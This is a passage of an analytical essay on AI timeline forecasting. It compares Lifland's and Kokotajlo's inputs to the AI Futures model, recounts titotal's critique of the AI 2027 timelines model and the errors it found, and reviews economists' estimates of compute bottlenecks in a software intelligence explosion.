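The biggest visible difference is in the horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland's figure is about 40 times Kokotajlo's, or 5.4 more doublings. At a constant 5.5 months each, those doublings would take two and a half years. Yet the model's medians for the two forecasters were only about a year apart, probably because both expected later doublings to go faster. There seems to be no published test that swaps their complete settings, so it is unclear how much the other inputs widened or narrowed the gap.

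Much of the gap between their final forecasts came from outside the model. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment before. A version of the group's earlier model had forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. By late 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

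Kokotajlo's adjustment is less clear, because the project published two versions of it. In one, he keeps the model's median and widens the range on both sides, which leaves the final forecasts about two and a half years apart, with roughly 60% of that gap coming from outside the model. In the other, he moves the median a year later, to 2030, which leaves them about a year and a half apart, with roughly a third of the gap coming from outside the model. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, which readers could not enter using the model's sliders.

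The model did change Kokotajlo's mind. It gave later dates than he would have guessed, and he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. The group's earlier equations had played a smaller part in its thinking. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts for that scenario came late in the project. Changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the group used the forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning.

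The forecasters' views on takeoff differ partly because they make different assumptions about research taste. Until August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's taste by 2.1 standard deviations on the scale of human researchers, while Kokotajlo's was 3. They also differed slightly on the advantage of top researchers over the median, which Lifland put at 3.7 times and Kokotajlo at 4. A year of such progress therefore multiplies the value AI gets from each experiment by about 2.4 under Lifland's settings and 3.8 under Kokotajlo's.

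### Kokotajlo's swap

Many people doubt that time horizons will grow superexponentially, so Kokotajlo also tried ordinary exponential growth and left his other inputs unchanged. The predicted arrival of the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. He then shortened the current doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, which brought the date forward to 2030.

Someone who rejects the acceleration can therefore reach nearly the same date as Kokotajlo by accepting the faster recent trend. Their main question would then be whether the four-month pace will last. Kokotajlo himself had doubts. He thought the pace might reflect a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) that companies could not sustain.

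He also doubted that he should have left his other inputs unchanged. To him, a horizon of a given length means AI is the better choice for shorter tasks and a human for longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. So anyone who insists on exponential growth must mean something different by the horizon, and may need a different threshold for the automated coder. Kokotajlo said this threshold was "up in the air" once the growth was exponential.

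The size of the effect also depends on the other settings. Another user who made the growth exponential on the website got 2042, eight years later than Kokotajlo's result.

### Why the date moved by five years

The builders also compared the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*. With median settings and accelerating time horizons, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

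| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item combines several corrections. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, however hard new ideas became to find. Its builders had not realised they were assuming this. The old model also overestimated AI systems that are better than today's but not yet superhuman coders. About half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic way of filling in the intermediate values.

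So about three of the five years came from changes to the equations and two from changes to the inputs, though the shares could depend on the order in which the builders made the changes. The builders attribute only 0.6 years to time horizons at 80% success having grown more slowly than they had expected. They had much the same evidence as before, but moved their model's date by several years because they found problems in their own equations. Two forecasters with different equations could easily differ by as much while agreeing on every fact about current AI.

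The new model's better equations did not necessarily make its forecast more accurate. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group forecast automated AI research in 2027, which is much closer to the old model's dates than to the new one's. But the old model had a bug and left out diminishing returns, so if its date turns out to be about right, that will be partly because its errors cancelled out.

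### Equations matter more for takeoff

Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year, and he thought disputes over how to model it mattered more for now than evidence about parameter values. He wanted to revisit the conditions for an intelligence explosion and the research steps that have to happen one after another, however many AI workers a company has.

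A correction in August 2026 supports his view. Until then, better algorithms in the model improved the company's AI immediately, whereas a real company must train a new AI to benefit from them. Lifland and colleagues added the training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Swapping Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings could not have revealed this problem, because both forecasters used the same mistaken equation.

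The forecasters also make large adjustments to takeoff by hand. In December, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster to publish a full set of inputs, dealt with the same omission by giving each simulated takeoff a randomly chosen maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. These adjustments are in effect small extra models that readers can't test with the sliders.

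But more evidence about parameter values arrived than Kokotajlo had expected. By August, an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation, suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than the group had thought. Lifland raised his estimate of that rate from 2.1 to 2.3 and his figure for top researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's values were already as high or higher, and he did not change them. In Lifland's settings, a year of progress at the 2025 pace now multiplies the value AI gets from each experiment by about 2.8, up from 2.4, while Kokotajlo's figure is still 3.8. The evaluation tested a quantity for which the two had already published different numbers, and Lifland's changes closed more than a quarter of the gap between them.

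### Did the gap narrow in 2026?

In April 2026 both forecasters moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project reports that new METR data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The gap shrank slightly, from a little over two years to about two, but it grew in proportion to the time remaining. Lifland's expected wait rose from about 1.6 times Kokotajlo's to about 1.9 times.

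By August the medians were 26 months apart. A reader pointed out that the two had not converged and asked which milestones would resolve their differences. Lifland replied that neither the gap in years nor the ratio of waiting times was quite the right measure. If one person expected an event tomorrow and the other in ten days, the ratio would be large but they would act much the same. He did find it "somewhat concerning" that the gap in years had stayed about the same. Another reply, apparently from a co-author, called this a growing source of angst and said the group should discuss it more, but neither reply named a milestone.

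In a discussion of the April update, the group replied to a reader with a list of evidence that would change its dates: clear acceleration in METR's trend, a reliable series of measurements of coding uplift, and AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. But each of these would probably move Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts in the same direction. Such evidence has high value of information for both forecasters but may do little to discriminate between their views.

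Some readers wanted more agreement, and one commented that if the authors could not persuade each other, studying their work was unlikely to change a reader's mind much either. Another reader found it useful to see three forecasters reach different dates from similar information. The second reader has a point, because a single group forecast would have hidden the disagreement that the separate settings show.

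### Replacing a disputed input

The August update also changed how the model estimates when an automated coder will arrive. It was uncertain which time horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend in time horizons would accelerate, which could change the date enormously. Lifland and colleagues therefore added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to time horizon, and gave most weight to uplift.

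When forecasters use uplift, they enter how much AI speeds up programmers today and how quickly that speedup is growing. The model then calculates how capable an automated coder must be. The builders still expect some acceleration in time horizons and have not settled the dispute over it, but it now affects the forecast much less.

Outside users may have helped bring about this change. In METR's February note, Kwa had criticised time horizon and argued that estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates. A member of the AI Futures Project doubted that uplift data were good enough yet, but after talking, the two agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be better by the end of 2026. The project also had its own reasons, since Kokotajlo had said in December that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if someone had the data. Still, Kwa and the project member had agreed on what was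 wrong with time horizon as an input and on what data would make replacing it worthwhile, and the project replaced it six months later.

Forecasters' new inputs partly depend on one another's views. Based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift above 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used 5 months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both thought it was slower. In the small uplift model described earlier, the 3.5-month pace would put the automated coder about 15 months away instead of 21. Kokotajlo's change brought him closer to Lifland, so their published settings differ less than their readings of the evidence do.

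The update also revealed that the forecasters had shared equations for months without noticing that they were not all predicting the same thing. The project's documentation had implied that their final forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention. But they had given these delays little thought, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the earlier gap between their all-things-considered forecasts may therefore have come from answering different questions. They now all forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible.

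### What finally brought the dates together

The gap seems to have narrowed in November 2026. If every member of the group thinks AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, their medians for that milestone are all December 2027 or earlier, and so at most about a year apart. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, which put it in October 2028 or later.

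Lifland had expected a later date, so his forecast had further to move in response to METR's report. No published parameter swap or exchange of arguments had produced a comparable change in the preceding eleven months. The forecasters still had not settled their earlier disagreement about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. That disagreement affects the date less when AI is already close to automating research, just as two people who disagree about a train's speed will give similar arrival times once it is almost at the station.

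The model had helped the forecasters state where they differed, but they already had much in common. They worked in the same organisation, had built the equations together and agreed that trends in AI's measured abilities are strong evidence of when AI will automate research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Mechanize could accept Lifland's doubling time and still reject his date. With the model's original sliders, it could come closest to expressing that view by requiring a longer time horizon, but this would present its objection to the measure as a belief that AI must score higher.

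## A critic and the authors of one model

Unlike Lifland and Kokotajlo, a skeptic may reject a model's equations, but can still use them if the code is public. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal did this with the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and called the model bad in the critique's title.

titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and one video about it drew millions of views. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. He and Kokotajlo then replied in a comment and offered titotal $500 for the mistakes it had identified. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* followed in late 2025, when the group was about to replace the model.

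### How the disputed model worked

Forecasters used the model to estimate when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. titotal focused on the simpler of the model's two versions. In that version, METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success, grew from 15 minutes until it reached the length that a forecaster thought a superhuman coder needs. Lifland put that length at ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster, put it at a month and a half.

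Progress could accelerate for two separate reasons. AI would speed up AI research, and doublings of the horizon might also become inherently easier, because an AI that can sustain a project for a year may need few new skills to sustain one for two years. Zvi, who blogs about AI, admits in his point-by-point assessment, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, that the two reasons confused him at first.

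Every simulation in the model included the research speedup. Only some included easier doublings, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and Lifland gave those simulations 45% of the weight. Most of the others were labelled "exponential", although the research speedup made them grow faster than exponentially. The write-up now explains this.

### Errors found and fixed

The most consequential error was in the research speedup. Lifland thought that AI was already making algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast as they would without it, and that a superhuman coder would raise this to 8.5 times. The code had to fill in the values between. At the halfway point, it used the geometric mean:

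√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

titotal ran the same formula backwards. It implied that algorithms were improving 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI had sped up this work by only 3–30%. For earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, as if researchers had then worked more slowly than they would have with no AI at all.

Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway value would then have been much lower:

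1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this alone moved the model's median date about nine months later. A verbal argument would probably have hidden the mistake, because the claim "AI helps researchers a little now and will soon help them a lot" is consistent with Jurkovic's estimate. The contradiction appeared only because the formula also produced a number for 2022.

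The model's other version started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human experts. titotal found that the simulations instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand.

| Source of the date | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
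| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left out the forecasters' own dates, which it had listed. The AI Futures Project agreed that the explanation had been unclear and that the benchmark step served little purpose. The replacement model omits that step.

The group had also publicised its forecast with a graph that neither version of the model had produced. The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Months later the group found that the graph's code had not applied the 15% correctly either. It apologised, but pointed out that the graph showed longer horizons in 2025 than the model's central path did. Compared with the model's actual path, new AI systems would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines.

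One argument for acceleration also had to be dropped. Companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished AI system, and the write-up had treated the shrinking delay as a sign that progress was speeding up. Zvi agreed with titotal that it suggests the opposite. If an early system was released seven months after it was finished and a later one after only one month, their release dates are six months closer together than their completion dates.

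Peter Johnson, another critic the group paid $500, found more problems. All the fixes, along with a few small improvements by the group, moved the simpler version's median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had first replied that titotal's points would not move their overall median significantly, but they later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible.

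### The dispute over superexponential growth

titotal objected most strongly to the simulations in which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even an infinite number of them take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach Lifland's ten working years, without any research speedup.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
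|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

If doublings get easier, starting from an AI whose horizon is 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The threshold also has little effect in that case. Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the forecast by 28 months if doublings are steady but by less than eight if they get easier.

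The date then depends mainly on the current doubling time and on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before. This reduction was fixed at 10% in the original model, and Lifland added uncertainty about it in an update. The 37 months would become 51 with a 5% reduction and 28 with a 15% reduction.

The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they must have been much harder for a much weaker AI. By that logic, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the puzzle about nanoseconds, because it treats the starting horizon and the doubling time as one assumption, but it doesn't justify the 10%.

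METR's data could not justify it either. METR had results for only 11 AI systems at the time, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, leaving out the earliest systems for some. The curves reach a ten-year horizon at very different times.

| Assumption | Date of a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 |
| Easier doublings and research speedup, with Jurkovic's settings | end of 2026 |
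| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and thought it would have suited its own blog, and Zvi thought that the model had, if anything, understated the uncertainty. Everyone therefore agreed that the data could not pick out one curve. titotal concluded that people should not base decisions on the one the group had picked, while the group thought that other arguments could favour it.

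Kokotajlo argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Another argument was that long projects mostly depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks depend on many kinds of specialised knowledge. An AI that improves at those few skills should therefore improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. With the model's settings, the horizon would also grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks without any research speedup. titotal could not see what would cause such a jump.

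Some of this dispute is about what "infinite horizon" means. The AI Futures Project uses the term to mean only that AI can do everything people can do, quickly and reliably enough. The term sounds absurd to people who think the horizon measures how difficult a task is in itself, since some tasks would be too hard for any AI.

Lifland tested how much easier doublings mattered to the forecast by rerunning his updated model without them. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still above 10%, compared with roughly 25–40% when he included them. So a forecaster who thought a superhuman coder by then was almost impossible must have disagreed about something besides easier doublings.

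This was only half of a parameter swap, because titotal declined to propose another model or give yearly forecasts. Without a second set of values, nobody could calculate how much of the gap between titotal and the group came from their disagreement about easier doublings. The exchange did not narrow that disagreement either, and by late 2025 the AI Futures Project thought its original 45% had been too low.

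Correcting the research speedup had also made the curve in which doublings get easier fit METR's past data better, while steady growth fitted the earliest systems worse. The group gave this little weight and admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since it had not compared the model with past data before publishing.

Later measurements ruled out the two fastest of titotal's curves, since the horizon was nowhere near ten years by November 2026. titotal had also suggested that the faster pace of 2024–2025 might be temporary, but it continued. If METR's one-hour horizon of March 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 7 hours by November 2026. The measured horizon was 27 hours, though METR had changed the tasks.

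If the first doubling took 4.5 months, steady growth would have given 22 hours and easier doublings would have given 48 hours, again without any research speedup. The actual figure is between the two, closer to steady growth. This still doesn't settle the question, because AI has also been speeding up research, and METR's trend does not show how much of the growth came from that speedup.

### Disputes about method

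titotal wanted a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone used it to make decisions, which is what physicists usually expect. The group thought that this would rule out any useful forecast of AI. It modelled some effects without data because it expected them to matter, and leaving them out would have meant adjusting the result by hand, where readers could not see the reasoning. titotal replied, in effect, that 11 data points cannot support so many parameters. Zvi accepted this as a point about curve fitting but noted that the forecasters had not chosen most of the parameters to fit that curve.

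They also disagreed about whether to adjust a fitted curve by judgment. When titotal let the RE-Bench data determine where scores would level off, the fit implied that scores had almost peaked. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that this ceiling was about 0.5, while METR's reference solutions score 1. Judgment clearly improved on the data here, because the ceiling of an S-shaped curve is hard to estimate from its early part. The case for entering the final dates by hand was weaker. Zvi did not object to the practice but thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early.

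The underlying disagreement was about how good a model must be before people should act on it. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed, but thought such plans must allow for AI arriving soon. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming it is far away. Zvi sided with Lifland, but agreed with another critic that the least bad model available can still be too poor to be useful.

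Rerunning the model couldn't settle this, because both sides could accept every output and still disagree about whether to use the model. They came closer to agreeing on how to present the forecast. titotal had complained that the graphs and appendices made the forecast look more rigorous than it was, and the group added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Who changed their forecasts

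The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

| | April 2025 | July or August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | end of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

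Only Lifland's July forecast change is recorded as linked to the corrections, and he also cited evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed his forecast again in November because of early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo changed his in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said events were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The critique therefore accounts for at most two years of Lifland's four-year change and perhaps none of Kokotajlo's. Because titotal had published no forecast, readers cannot tell whether the replies changed titotal's mind.

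### Free parameters and intuition

Some readers judged the model more harshly than titotal had. They suspected that the forecasters had set the free parameters to match what they already believed, which would make the model no better evidence than the forecasters' intuitions. Some evidence supported this suspicion. The forecasters had entered the RE-Bench dates by hand, and the group admits that it spent little time choosing the curve. Lifland said that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

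Lifland himself expected a superhuman coder around 2030, but the two versions of the model gave August 2027 and December 2028, which suggests that he didn't simply tune it to his own view. The model had also changed both forecasters' timelines before publication, in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project records that Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence went from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than he expected. Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to 2028 two months later, mainly because of the reasoning behind the RE-Bench version. But Kokotajlo suspected that he found this reasoning convincing because recent events had already changed his intuitions.

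The corrections then moved the model's date from August 2027 to within about a year of Lifland's own estimate of 2030. His intuition had been closer to the corrected result than the original result was. That counts against the charge that the model merely restated his beliefs, but it also shows that the original calculation was little reason to override them.

The group's best defence is that publishing the model let other people correct it. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review, and Zvi answered that titotal's critique was the peer review. The critique was thorough, but titotal wrote it in their spare time and only because *AI 2027* had become famous. The faulty speedup formula had been public for about two months by then.

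Publishing the model also helped correct some intuitions much more than others. titotal could check what the speedup formula implied about the past against Jurkovic's estimate. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time was harder to check, so Lifland tried estimating the difficulty of various jumps in task length without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years.

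These answers suggest that the curve should start gently and steepen later. The group could not find a better curve that was equally simple, so it kept the old one and set the reduction to 8% in the replacement model. It rejected 30% partly because it fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Lifland had made his estimates without knowing what they implied, but the group knew when it decided how to use them. A purely verbal argument that doublings get easier would have been just as open to dispute, but it would not have committed him to a constant rate that his own estimates contradicted.

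## Estimating a disputed parameter

Lifland could only guess how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Economists have tried to measure another disputed parameter, the extent to which extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. A company that automated AI research could soon have the equivalent of millions more researchers but roughly the same chips.

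Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, think it plausible that such a company's software would keep improving faster and faster without more hardware. Ege Erdil and others who have worked at Epoch AI put more weight on bottlenecks. They argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments need chips. Researchers can use the chips more cleverly for a while, but eventually adding more researchers helps little. As the easy ideas run out, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows. Davidson sets out this argument and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

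### A formula for the bottleneck

Both sides have argued using the constant elasticity of substitution formula, which also appears in the AI Futures Model:

research output = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research output here means the speed at which AI software improves. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the exponent ρ sets how well one can replace the other. Let compute, labour and output all equal 1 today, and give the two inputs equal weight. If ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, even unlimited labour can then raise the speed only to

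maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

Economists usually convert ρ into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which describes how companies respond to prices. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. This ratio doubles if σ is 1 and rises by 41% if σ is 0.5.

| Exponent ρ | Elasticity σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
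|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Raising the elasticity from 0.67 to 0.83 multiplies the maximum speed by eight, and raising it to 1 removes the maximum. Yet these values give similar speeds at first. With ten times the labour, the speed is 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 at an elasticity of 1. Observing the early stages of automation would therefore tell forecasters little about the maximum speed, or whether there is one.

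In a blog post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in AI research. It instead used an estimate from American manufacturing, about 0.7, and concluded that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 would cap progress at about six times today's speed.

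Whether a sixfold speedup is enough depends on what counts as an explosion. Davidson defines one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, that increase would normally take ten and a half years. With equal weights, fitting it into one year would require an elasticity above 0.77, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The figure Epoch AI borrowed is just below 0.77.

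### Davidson's reply

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. These estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

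Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That can take a factory decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise its own research in days or weeks.

Davidson bases his estimate of ρ mainly on how fast software could improve if unlimited superintelligent researchers worked with today's chips. He finds a maximum below ten times the current pace implausible, and even 30 times seems rather low to him, because the researchers could test ideas at a smaller scale, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

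This method infers an input from an output, and nobody has observed either one. It does replace an obscure exponent with a question that AI researchers can picture. But a skeptic can answer that the maximum speed is low, as Davidson acknowledges.

Davidson also questions whether compute is the right input. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic might say that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world has enough chips to run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

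He ended with a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, and was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion at all.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Four months later, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) published an estimate for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute that went into each company's models, and measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the slope of that relationship on a logarithmic scale.

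The slope was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

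The estimates differ because, relative to wages, the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments.

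In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an elasticity above 1 makes a software-only explosion possible if the returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the estimate uses compute or experiments.

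Most of their robustness checks kept the two estimates on opposite sides of 1.

| Version | Using compute | Using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 falls below their own threshold of 1. It is only about one standard error below, so it does not establish a bottleneck either. The standard error in the main result was 0.34, which is wider than the range from Epoch AI's 0.7 to Davidson's upper value of 1. Even if everyone agreed on the specification, this dataset would be too small to distinguish between those two values.

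The experiments version has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption kept the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so their data could not test Davidson's claim that such experiments have become scarcer. They also warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

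The ratio may also have been far from a third. According to a later estimate, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A constant error would cancel out of the regression, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

### What an experiment would have to detect

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI then argued for a different kind of evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Ho and Whitfill also wanted to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If the algorithms usually do, near-frontier experiments matter less. They did not expect these experiments to settle the debate, partly because a test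 at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had co-written a paper that called their own 2025 findings inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggested an experiment in which AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Companies could save money by using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiment. The cheapest option was to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

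The managers' answers would be more useful for estimating the weight α than the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 40% at 0.83 and by 41% at 1. No manager could tell the last two apart. A trial with ten times the AI labour would give a better estimate of the elasticity, since the speeds in the first column of the earlier table range from 1.8 to 3.2. It could rule out a severe bottleneck, but it would need to be very precise to distinguish Davidson's lower value from his upper one.

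The maximum speed also depends on the weight, α. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of an AI company's research spending. If that share is the right value for α, the maximum speed at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 times to about 7.6 times, and Davidson's explosion could not happen at a pace of tripling each year.

A high compute share can stop an explosion even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no maximum speed. The outcome then depends on the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if the returns are above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were above 1 in all three areas of AI they studied, but with wide uncertainty. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, they divide these returns by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

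Davidson had written that the returns looked comfortably high enough at an elasticity of 1. He and Epoch AI's authors could therefore agree on the number they first disputed and still reach different conclusions.

### Getting by without the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the formula because they think nobody understands how human researchers, AI and experiments combine. They think it is enough to measure how much research productivity rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, as measured by Epoch AI's benchmark index. On their rough calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, the actual figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising.

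Comparing 9% with 15% tests whether the feedback loop is strong enough now, but not whether it would weaken later as experiments ran short, which the elasticity was supposed to predict. The 9% also depends on how much faster AI makes engineers, and the paper cites figures from 1.4 to 4 times.

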